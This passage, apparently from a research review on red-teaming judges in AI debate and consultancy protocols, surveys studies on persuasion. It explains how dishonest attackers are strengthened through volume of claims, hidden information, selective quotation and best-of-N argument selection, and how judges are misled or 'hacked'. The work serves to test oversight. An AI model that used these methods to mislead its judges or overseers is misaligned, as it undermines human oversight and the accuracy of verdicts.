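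The AI beat every class of human persuader and also won over more opponents. Among listeners who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human classes. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per listener, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

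Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each individual persuader was, and none of the 318 estimates, which count returning debaters twice, exceeded the AI's average. The highest was 9.9 points, four points below the AI. A statistical adjustment pulled each person's estimate towards the average of their class, which is sensible when most people had only 10 or 20 conversations. Without that adjustment, three people appeared to beat the AI at the 5% significance level, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if everyone had equaled it.

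When the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The initial effect matters more for a judge who gives a verdict immediately after reading the arguments.

### What coaching changed

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the elite debaters. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's attitude, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they shifted attitudes by 9.7 points relative to control, the largest human effect in the study. But the estimated improvement was 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so it may have been zero.

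The AI's 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters in the table is based on the AI's average across three experiments. In their own experiment, the debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points, and after coaching they trailed it by 4.1 points in the second experiment. The change from 6.0 to 4.1 is the relevant one because each figure compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment. Only about 1.0 point of that 1.9-point change came from better debating, and the rest presumably came from a somewhat lower AI effect in the second experiment.

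### Speed and the number of claims

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To see how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI persuaders to human length and speed.

The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers controlled length by setting a new target each day of (E − pM)/(1 − p) words, where E is the debaters' average length, p is the share of the data already collected and M is the model's average so far. If E is 51 and the model has averaged 60 words over the first half of the data, the next target is 42. The slowed-down AI averaged 55 words per message and 92 seconds per reply.

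When the AI was restricted, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The unrestricted AI beat the restricted version by 4.2 points, and it didn't do so by keeping people talking for longer, since conversations with the two versions had about the same number of turns.

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed and length matter because they let a persuader make more factual claims. An automated system counted the checkable claims in each conversation and looked them up on the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjustment for the number of claims, the difference in persuasive effect between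 human and AI persuaders was not statistically significant.

That is strong evidence of an association, but nobody varied the number of claims while holding length and speed fixed. One comparison also fits the explanation poorly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from roughly 3 to 4.6. They then tied with the restricted AI, which made about 12. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have won. The debaters must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing claims better suited to the listener.

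Accuracy seems to have mattered little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Listeners also barely noticed falsehoods, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Mistakes by the automated fact-checker would weaken that correlation somewhat, but listeners who heard more inaccurate claims still felt they had learned as much as those who heard accurate ones.

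This result matters for judge red-teaming because it concerns attack by volume, which human attackers are poorly equipped to carry out. By the averages above, a coached debater wrote under 300 words in a conversation and the AI wrote about 1,900, so a judge who withstands the debater has not been tested against that volume of argument.

### Recruiting and ranking human attackers

Finding better persuaders seems to help only a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, world-class debaters outperformed random crowd workers by 3.6 points, while the AI outperformed the debaters by 4.6 points. Within each class of persuaders, individuals differed little in true skill, with a typical spread of about 0.7 points. Laypeople selected through a tournament were within 1.1 points of the debaters, so a tournament may be a good substitute for hiring champions. However, some of these laypeople's advantage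 over random laypeople could be due to the higher pay and three hours of practice they also received.

Experimenters should measure attackers again after selecting them, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Suppose 50 attackers each fool a judge 30% of the time and take part in 20 debates. The best record among them will probably be about 50% through luck alone. Reporting the winner's tournament score as error under attack would greatly overstate the attacker's strength. Using new judges and new questions for the final measurement avoids this problem.

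Attackers' pay should depend on whether the judge accepts wrong answers, and it should not reward honest wins so well that attackers neglect dishonest ones. High pay alone seems to achieve little, since canvassers paid £140 an hour did no better than debaters paid £30, although the two groups differed in many other ways. Feedback after each debate is easy to provide, and Michael and colleagues gave it so that participants could adjust their strategies. For technical questions, it may be best to pair a subject expert with an experienced debater, because few people both know the subject well and are good at misleading others about it.

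The experimenter should also remove the tells that Irving and Askell worried about. Text hides them better than speech, and both sides' messages should reach the judge at the same time. Otherwise a judge may score well by noticing hesitation that a model would never show.

### Where human attackers are still useful

For one-sided persuasion by text without a tight word limit, people are now a weaker proxy for superhuman persuaders than current models are. An experimenter who uses only human attackers in an unrestricted consultancy will probably underestimate how well existing systems could persuade the judge, let alone future ones.

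It's less clear how far this extends to debate. Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners heard no opponent to correct false claims, and the policy issues had no agreed right answer, so a listener who changed position had not necessarily made an error. No one had trained the listeners to resist persuasion or paid them for being right. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, which suggests that well-prepared judges might narrow it further.

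Word limits could matter even more. Michael and colleagues allowed about 125 words per turn and hid how long each speech took to write. Such rules would remove most of the AI's advantage in volume. The tie between coached debaters and the restricted AI suggests that skilled people could be a reasonable proxy for the models in that study, but they would still be a doubtful proxy for a system that can write a more persuasive 125 words than any person.

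People's main remaining strength is inventing strategies. The OpenAI debaters discovered evasions, shifting definitions and obfuscated arguments while trying to win, without being given those tactics beforehand. People can also notice what confuses a particular judge and change tactics within a debate, and no training has made them reluctant to argue for something false. Newer models may not share GPT-4's weakness as a dishonest adviser, but Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't settle that, because arguing for a contestable policy is different from defending an answer known to be wrong.

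People can also attack in ways that text experiments leave out. A dishonest adviser might talk to a judge in person or already be a trusted colleague. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to either case. But they cite earlier research in which video made political messages only slightly more persuasive, and in their own study, conversations built on stories, values or listening were no more persuasive than those built on facts. Spoken contact is worth testing if the real protocol allows it, though there is no strong reason to expect a large effect.

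People can't attack a judge at large scale or use knowledge that no human has. A judge's low error rate against human debaters is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand attacks by volume or wide search, and almost no evidence about how it would handle arguments that depend on new concepts.

An obvious remedy is to give human attackers AI help. The coached debaters come closest to this, but they used AI only to prepare. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled pasting for everyone during the conversations and prevented persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, which they acknowledge may have slowed people down. A person who could paste in model-written text would be much less constrained, so the small gain from coaching is weak evidence about the effect of live assistance.

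An experimenter could test whether people add anything to a model's attacks by comparing three attackers on the same questions: a person alone, a model alone, and a person who directs the model and edits its drafts. If the person with the model does best, human judgment is adding something the model lacks, which should be visible in the tactics of the winning transcripts. If the model alone does as well as the pair, human attackers would be more useful for inventing new tactics than for delivering them.

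## Attackers who know more than the judge

Experimenters can strengthen an attacker by hiding information from the judge, without finding a better persuader. A debater who has read a report that the judge hasn't seen can choose which parts to mention, and the judge can't tell what was left out. Someone judging a much more capable AI system would be in a similar position, because the system would be able to use considerations that the judge had missed. In the experiment, however, the experimenters also have the report, so they know the right answer and can count the judge's mistakes.

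Irving and colleagues described this approach, which uses an attacker who knows more than the judge in place of one who thinks better. It takes few resources, works with ordinary people or models as attackers, and lets the experimenter widen or narrow the knowledge gap. But it assumes that judges who lack information go wrong in much the same way as judges who lack ability.

### Hiding a story from the judge

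Most experiments of this kind use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and other documents of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which AI models act as both the debaters and the judge.

The experimenter starts with a question about a story and two possible answers, one correct and one wrong. For example, the question might be why a starship captain turned back, with the correct answer that she had taken a bribe and the wrong answer that the ship was low on fuel. Both debaters receive the story, while the judge receives only the question and the two answers. Each debater argues for an assigned answer, usually over three rounds, and marks any quotations from the story. A program searches the story for the exact words of each quotation and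 labels it verified or unverified. The judge, who knows what the labels mean, reads the transcript and picks an answer, which the experimenter compares with the answer key.

The labels prevent a dishonest debater from inventing evidence, such as a scene in which the fuel runs out, which the judge would otherwise have no way to detect. The debater has to work with what the story contains. But if the captain tells her crew that fuel is low, and a later scene shows a full tank, the debater can quote her announcement and leave out the tank. The judge then sees a verified quotation supporting a false conclusion. So the design mainly tests deception by selective evidence.

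In their consultancy tests, Kenton and colleagues ran each question twice, with the adviser arguing once for each answer. They also had judges answer with no story and no adviser, a baseline needed to interpret error rates under attack. If a judge picks the wrong answer 45% of the time unaided and 65% of the time with a dishonest adviser, the adviser's arguments added only 20 percentage points to the error rate.

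### Sandwiching

The hidden-text design is a form of sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 as a way to study the oversight of superhuman systems using existing models. Sandwiching involves a non-expert, an AI system that is better than the non-expert at some task, and an expert who is better still. The non-expert tries to get correct answers out of the system without the expert's help, and the expert checks them at the end. In QuALITY experiments, the answer key takes the expert's place.

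Samuel Bowman and colleagues put the idea into practice in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Their participants answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and questions from QuALITY about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed. They could chat with an unreliable AI assistant, and the instructions suggested asking it for the best arguments for and against each answer, checking that its quotations were real, and resetting it from time to time because it tended to stick to its mistakes. Participants with the assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people working unaided.

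That experiment tests whether people can get good answers from an unreliable adviser. The assistant made mistakes, but nobody had assigned it wrong answers to defend. Red-teaming a judge would require an attacker with that assignment.

### Weakening the judge

Experimenters can also create the same gap by weakening the judge. Bowman and colleagues did this with a time limit, so participants had the story but could not use most of it. Another way is to have a small model judge debates between large ones. Kenton and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and three weaker models as judges, which let them run far more debates than they could have with people.

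How a judge is weakened affects which mistakes it makes. A time limit imitates an attacker who produces material faster than the judge can read it, and it leaves the judge's reasoning mostly intact. A smaller model may reason badly about material it has read in full. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge in Kenton and colleagues' study, had this problem. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 of its wrong verdicts on simple logic puzzles, such as deciding from a list of rules whether a cat is herbivorous. Eleven came from the judge's own logical errors, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. Most adults could probably follow such a puzzle, so a dishonest debater's success against this judge is weak evidence that it would succeed against human judges.

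A judge can also be too weak to learn anything from a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the small model Gemma-3-4B answered 72.3% of questions correctly on its own. After reading debates, it answered 47.5% correctly, slightly worse than guessing, even though every debate included an honest debater. Such a result suggests that the judge can't process debates at all, in which case a stronger attacker would have little left to exploit.

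### Information gaps and capability gaps compared

Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap with the same models. In three of their nine tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, everyone saw the same material, and the debaters' only advantage was that they were better models. The ninth task added images, and the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

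When the text was hidden from the judges, debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate, although judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. When judges and debaters saw the same material, debate helped GPT-3.5 somewhat, made no statistically significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made both the weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debates between copies of itself.

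The debaters' skill also mattered more when information was hidden from the judge. On hidden-text tasks, debaters with higher Elo ratings produced more accurate verdicts. On tasks with nothing hidden, the ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on debaters for information they can't get themselves. So an experimenter who used only hidden texts would probably overestimate how much a debater's strength affects the verdict.

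Tests that assign wrong answers at random probably underestimate how often judges will err under attack. In the same study, Kenton and colleagues looked at open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it would have chosen itself. The adviser was wrong on 12% of hidden-text questions and 16% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden. Judges were worse at catching these wrong answers than at catching assigned ones, presumably because those questions were harder than average. A future attacker that can choose when to lie would presumably favor hard questions too.

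These experiments used models that are now more than two years old, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. But later work with newer models also found that a capability gap doesn't reliably produce the benefits seen with hidden texts.

### Newer models with nothing hidden

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and defended it. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as a critic, stating whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which saw everything the debaters saw, then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which had the same proposer but no critic.

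The table shows the share of problems each model could solve alone and how much the judge's score changed when a critic took part. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
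| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. One of these gains is sensitive to wording, and shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

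The gap in solving ability did not predict which judges would benefit. The first two pairings had almost identical gaps of 8.5 and 8.7 points but different results, and the third had a 13-point gap and no gain. Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims for itself. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate failed. For example, among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. The researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings, and the two conditions always held or failed together.

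Hiding a text from the judge nearly satisfies both conditions, because debaters who have read the story know more about it than the judge does, and a program checks their quotations. A capability gap doesn't guarantee either condition. For judge red-teaming, the judge's willingness to check may be the more important condition, since a judge that accepts a critic's word might also accept a liar's. The study didn't test this, because its debaters argued only for positions they held.

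### People who lack facts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* relied on a general capability gap, but the improvement it found in human judges may reflect an information gap more. One question was about US policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. Anyone who knows about Concorde has a good chance of answering it, but without that knowledge a judge is in much the same position as one who hasn't read the story. The researchers describe their questions as structurally simple and difficult mainly because of their specialized content.

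Unlike the hidden-text design, the experiment had no verified quotations, so debaters could assert falsehoods outright. In the supersonic debate, the dishonest side argued that the United States could not have banned something that didn't functionally exist. Even so, only 4% of the 92 judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one after a debate, while 21% switched from wrong to right. Among the 80 judges in consultancy, 23% switched from right to wrong and 20% from wrong to right. The consultancy judges' average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

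Unlike the human judges, the AI judges already knew most of the answers. Five commercial models answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly before reading anything. Debate significantly improved only one of them, GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. If so, the difference between the human and AI judges may be due more to how much they knew beforehand than to how well they evaluate arguments.

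### When judges already know the answer

Judges' own knowledge may also explain part of Bowman and colleagues' result. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found that, on MMLU, participants who answered correctly had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when participants had sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest.

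Copying the assistant's answer to every question a person can't answer can look like successful oversight. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions, and the assistant is right 70% of the time. The person then gets 40% + 60% × 70%, or 82%, right. That is better than the assistant alone or the 55% the person would get by guessing on the unknown questions, although the person never evaluated anything the assistant wrote. If an attacker argued for a wrong answer to every question, the same person would accept the wrong answer on 60% of them.

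The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. People may have needed fewer messages for easier questions, which would produce the same pattern without any deference. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no such relationship, probably because participants couldn't know the answers without reading the story. That is an advantage of hidden or time-limited texts over exam questions.

Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment in which nothing was deliberately hidden. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Participants answered 73% of questions correctly with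 the suggestions and 74% without them, while GPT-4 alone got 75%.

More worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing the research. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. They had access to plenty of relevant information but often didn't know what to look for or how to interpret it. Hiding a story from the judge doesn't create this problem, because almost anyone can understand the decisive passage once a debater quotes it.

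### What hidden information leaves out

Hidden information is a good proxy for an attacker that wins by choosing what to reveal, but a poor one for an attacker whose reasoning the judge couldn't follow even with the full text. QuALITY questions rarely require a long argument. Kenton and colleagues note that extra rounds of debate didn't help judges in earlier work on QuALITY, which may mean the opening arguments are enough and debaters gain little from exposing flaws in each other's reasoning.

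The text also limits how much more the debater can know than the judge. A competent debater who has read a 5,000-token story knows nearly everything in it. A better model, even a superhuman one, may choose better quotations and argue more persuasively, but it would know hardly any more about the story. A longer or more technical text allows a larger gap in knowledge, but it also makes the answer key harder to establish.

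Debate tests also mostly lack rare inputs and arguments tailored to the judge. The debater typically knows nothing about the judge, and the experimenter draws the questions from an ordinary dataset, so neither can search for the unusual cases that this judge gets wrong. Kenton and colleagues did see something close to a search for weak points when they hid nothing from the judge. They examined 12 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's wrong verdicts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had exploited the ambiguity. In two more, the debater had led an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

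Because of these omissions, a hidden-text experiment could underestimate the error a stronger attacker would cause. It could also overestimate it, because judges in practice can often read the documents under dispute, and withholding them may produce mistakes that would never happen in a real debate. Error under attack in a hidden-text experiment is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the error the target attacker could cause.

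### Controls

Judges can sometimes find the right answer from verified quotations without relying on the debaters' arguments. According to Kenton and colleagues, experiments on QuALITY that Akbir Khan and colleagues published in 2024 suggest that quotations contributed more than arguments to judges' accuracy, since judges did better with the quotations alone. A low error rate in such an experiment may show mainly that the program checking the quotations works. To test for this, the experiment should include some judges who see only the quotations and others who see the full arguments without verification labels. If the error rate is just as low with quotations alone, the experiment has revealed little about how judges respond to persuasion. If the error rate rises sharply without the labels, the result applies only where a similar checking program would be available.

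Experimenters can find out whether judges already know the answers by asking them before the debate, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did. A judge who guesses between two options will be right half the time, so it helps to record confidence as well. For AI judges, newly written stories are safer than published ones, which may have been in the training data.

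Experimenters should also check whether judges do more than defer. Constant deference is easy to spot when the experimenter assigns the answers to be defended at random, but not in open consultancy, where a judge who always defers to an adviser that is right 88% of the time also scores 88%. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any protocol with both open consultancy and simple deference.

The most informative control is to give some judges the full text, and enough time to read it, while keeping the attacker the same. Suppose judges under attack are wrong 40% of the time without the text. If that falls to 5% with the text, the attack depended almost entirely on concealment. If it falls only to 30%, the attacker is misleading people who have all the information they need, which is much more like the effect of a capability gap.

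Finally, judges may reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, in which experts have marked or described the errors in flawed solutions. An experimenter can ask judges to identify the flaw and compare their answers with the experts'. Some of the coding examples are arguments that correctly classify a program as right or wrong but misidentify its errors. Counting only correct verdicts would score these as successes. If a judge rejects a false claim because of an imaginary flaw, an attacker could win the judge over by addressing that flaw and leaving the real one in place.

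## Selecting the most persuasive of many sampled arguments

Experimenters can make an attacker argue better through best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N arguments, a scorer rates them, and the judge sees only the highest-rated one. This works because a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt produces different arguments, some more persuasive than others. The method doesn't require recruiting a more skilled person or hiding anything from the judge, and it imitates an attacker that can draft many arguments in private before presenting one.

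### The procedure

A test of a judge goes as follows:

1. The experimenter picks a question with a known answer and assigns the attacker a wrong answer.
2. The attacker model writes N arguments for the wrong answer from the same prompt, with enough randomness for them to differ.
3. The scorer reads each argument and estimates how likely the judge is to accept it.
4. The judge sees the highest-rated argument, together with the opponent's argument if the protocol is debate.
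5. If there are more turns, the attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 with the transcript so far added to its prompt.
6. The judge gives a verdict, and the experimenter records whether it was wrong.

The main decision is who scores the arguments. A model judge can score them itself, which gives the best available prediction of its verdict. People are too slow for this. At five minutes per argument, one person would need 83 hours to rate 1,000 arguments for a single turn. Tests with human judges therefore use a surrogate judge, a model that stands in for the human.

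Experimenters usually score an argument by asking a model which answer is right and reading off the probability it gives to the attacker's answer. An argument that gets 62% then ranks above one that gets 58%, whereas a scorer that only accepted or rejected arguments would leave many of them tied. The scorer should see only what the judge will see, because a scorer that has read a story the judge hasn't read may reject a lie that would have fooled the judge. It also helps to limit length, or the scorer may pick the longest argument.

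### How much difference N makes

Researchers often describe the amount of selection by how far it moves the model away from its ordinary output. For any argument, one can divide the probability that best-of-N presents it by the probability that the model writes it in a single draw, and take the natural logarithm of the result. The average of this number over the arguments that best-of-N presents is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. For best-of-N it is at most

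ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula comes from ranking every argument the model might write on a scale from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest score), so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of N draws lands at a point u with density N·u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the divergence. Ties in score make the true divergence smaller than the formula's value. If the scorer gave every argument the same rating, for example, selection would change nothing and the divergence would be zero.

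The divergence is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms where bits use base 2, so one nat is about 1.44 bits. At N = 10 the divergence is 1.40 nats. Since e^1.40 is about 4, the selected argument is typically about four times as likely to appear under best-of-10 as in a single draw.

The table shows how much more persuasive the best of N arguments would be than the model's average argument if persuasiveness were normally distributed across the model's arguments and the scorer ranked them perfectly.

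| N | Divergence (nats) | Expected best argument (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.2 |
| 3,000 | 7.01 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.9 |

The most persuasive of 16 sampled arguments is, on average, about 1.8 standard deviations more persuasive than the mean, and doubling that gain takes about 3,000 samples. Returns diminish so quickly that most experiments stop at a few dozen. The gain also depends on the size of the standard deviation. If a model's arguments are all about equally persuasive, selecting among them achieves little, however many are sampled.

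Real persuasiveness may not follow a normal distribution. There might be a rare argument that almost always works, but selection can find it only if the model writes it. If the model writes it once in a million samples, it has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples. More generally, best-of-N can't make any argument more than N times as likely as it is in a single sample. Quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of options, have a similar limit.

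### When the scorer and the judge disagree

The table also assumes a perfect scorer. If an argument's score has a correlation of 0.5 with its real effect on the judge, and both are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 16 arguments is only 0.9 standard deviations more persuasive than average, instead of 1.8. Under these assumptions, more samples would still help, but only half as much as with a perfect scorer, and in practice they can eventually make the selected argument less persuasive.

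*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this using reward models, which are trained to predict which response people will prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used one of them to pick the best of N responses, and had the large model rate the chosen response. As N grew, the large model's rating first rose and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimization.

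For best-of-N, the change in the large model's rating fitted the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence in nats, and α and β depend on the small model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it still predicted the ratings accurately when they tested it up to 60,000. The change peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value of d, where the divergence is four times as large. So if the rating peaked at 2 nats, or about 19 samples, selecting from about 8,100 samples (8 nats) would cancel the whole gain.

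This affects judge red-teaming in two ways. If the small model is a surrogate judge and the large one stands in for the human judge, then past the peak, the selected arguments score higher with the surrogate but persuade the human less. A test with a huge N and a poor scorer could therefore make the human judge look safer than they are. If the small model is instead the judge and the large one represents the truth, the same curve describes judge hacking, because the attacker keeps gaining approval while its answers get worse.

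Better scorers help in the first case. Gao and colleagues got higher ratings from the large model when they trained the small one on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small model was hardly better than chance. The study used general responses to instructions, and the large model, which stood in for humans, may have simpler preferences than people do. The exact location of the peak is therefore weak evidence about debate. It is safer to try several values of N and measure error under attack with the real judge for each.

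### Selected arguments in debate and consultancy

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) applied best-of-N to the hidden-story design described earlier. The debaters were four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. GPT-4-Turbo also scored the arguments, without access to the story. To limit the effect of length, they asked for about 100 words per argument and rejected anything outside 70 to 150.

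The researchers compared best-of-N with critique-and-refinement, in which a model writes several critiques of a draft, the scorer picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises the draft. Both methods made debaters more persuasive, but best-of-N worked better. It also outperformed a combination of the two methods that used the same number of model calls. The researchers suggest that writing a useful critique is harder than recognizing a good argument.

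Claude 2.1 with a single sample served as the baseline, with an Elo rating of 0. Choosing the best of four samples raised its rating to 79, which implies an expected win rate of about 61% against the single-sample version. GPT-3.5 was rated −60 even with 16 samples, so it was still less persuasive than Claude 2.1 with one. GPT-4-Turbo's gains leveled off after 16 samples, but this may not be a real ceiling, because the run with 32 samples also used a higher randomness setting, which could have produced worse arguments.

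In debate, where both sides used selection, more persuasive debaters led model judges to more accurate verdicts, but in consultancy more persuasive advisers led them to less accurate ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers, so selection could do more to improve their arguments for wrong ones. With GPT-4-Turbo, the scores of the 16 candidates also varied more when the debater was defending a wrong answer, so discarding the weak ones made more difference.

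The consultancy result calls for some caution. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, apparently discussing this experiment, points out that the model judge believed the adviser about 90% of the time, which keeps its accuracy near 50% however skilled the adviser is. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) later trained models to debate and again found that judge accuracy rose with debating skill, but found no relationship between skill and accuracy in consultancy.

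Khan and colleagues also tested human judges, who read the best of 16 arguments from GPT-4-Turbo. In 953 judgments on 47 questions, they were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. About half of the advisers in the consultancies were honest, and the dishonest ones caused more of the errors, so judges with a dishonest adviser were wrong somewhere between 22% and 44% of the time. No matching group read unselected GPT-4-Turbo arguments on the same questions, so we can't tell how much of this error selection caused.

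The debate figure doesn't measure the attacker well either, because in 67% of the wrong debate verdicts the honest debater had used the evidence poorly, usually by choosing bad quotations. Letting both sides select from many sampled arguments is reasonable for testing debate as a protocol, but in judge red-teaming only the attacker should be able to.

### Selection against human listeners

A much larger experiment isolated how selection affects persuasion of people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had models discuss UK political issues with 76,977 participants across three studies. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. In some conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn, or 20 in the last study,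 and the fine-tuned GPT-4o chose one. This was best-of-N sampling, since the persuading model's weights didn't change. Other groups in the second study talked to models that the researchers had retrained on successful conversations.

In open models with only basic conversational training, selection increased the shift in listeners' attitudes by 2.32 percentage points. It raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which at least matched one version of GPT-4o. Retraining on successful conversations added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

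Selection helped commercial models much less. The average gain was 0.63 points, with no gain in the second study and 0.80 points in the third. The increase from 12 to 20 candidates can't explain much of the difference between the studies, since it raises the best candidate's expected advantage over the average by only about 15% if persuasiveness is normally distributed. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in *Levers* that commercial models give more consistent replies, which leaves the scorer less to choose from. If they are right, best-of-N will be a weak way to strengthen many of the models that experimenters most want to use.

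All the candidates at a given turn came from the same prompt, and the researchers think selecting across prompts would probably have worked better. Prompting a model to persuade with facts and evidence, rather than simply to be persuasive, added 2.29 points, about as much as selection added for the open models. An experimenter could get more variety without generating more candidates by drawing four from each of five prompts instead of 20 from one.

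Selection also lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, possibly because it favored replies that made more claims. The procedure did not reward falsehood, and false claims may not have made the replies more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

Like the later comparison with expert persuaders, this experiment measured influence, not how often judges err under attack. But it shows that a model can learn to predict persuasiveness accurately enough for selection to work. The scorer needed tens of thousands of real conversations to do this, far more than most judge tests could collect.

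### Searching a tree of replies

Choosing the most persuasive opening argument is of limited use if the opponent has a good reply. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, published a version of best-of-N that takes replies into account. A proposer model solves a problem, a critic attacks the solution, and the proposer may then rebut the critique. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both proposer and critic, and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B as judge.

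For each question, the proposer writes 50 solutions. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution, and the proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique, which produces a tree of 50,000 complete debates. Generating the 2,500 critiques and 50,000 rebuttals takes 52,500 model calls and costs about $500 per question, while judging costs about $3. The judge reads each debate and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The judge's score is the probability it assigns to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

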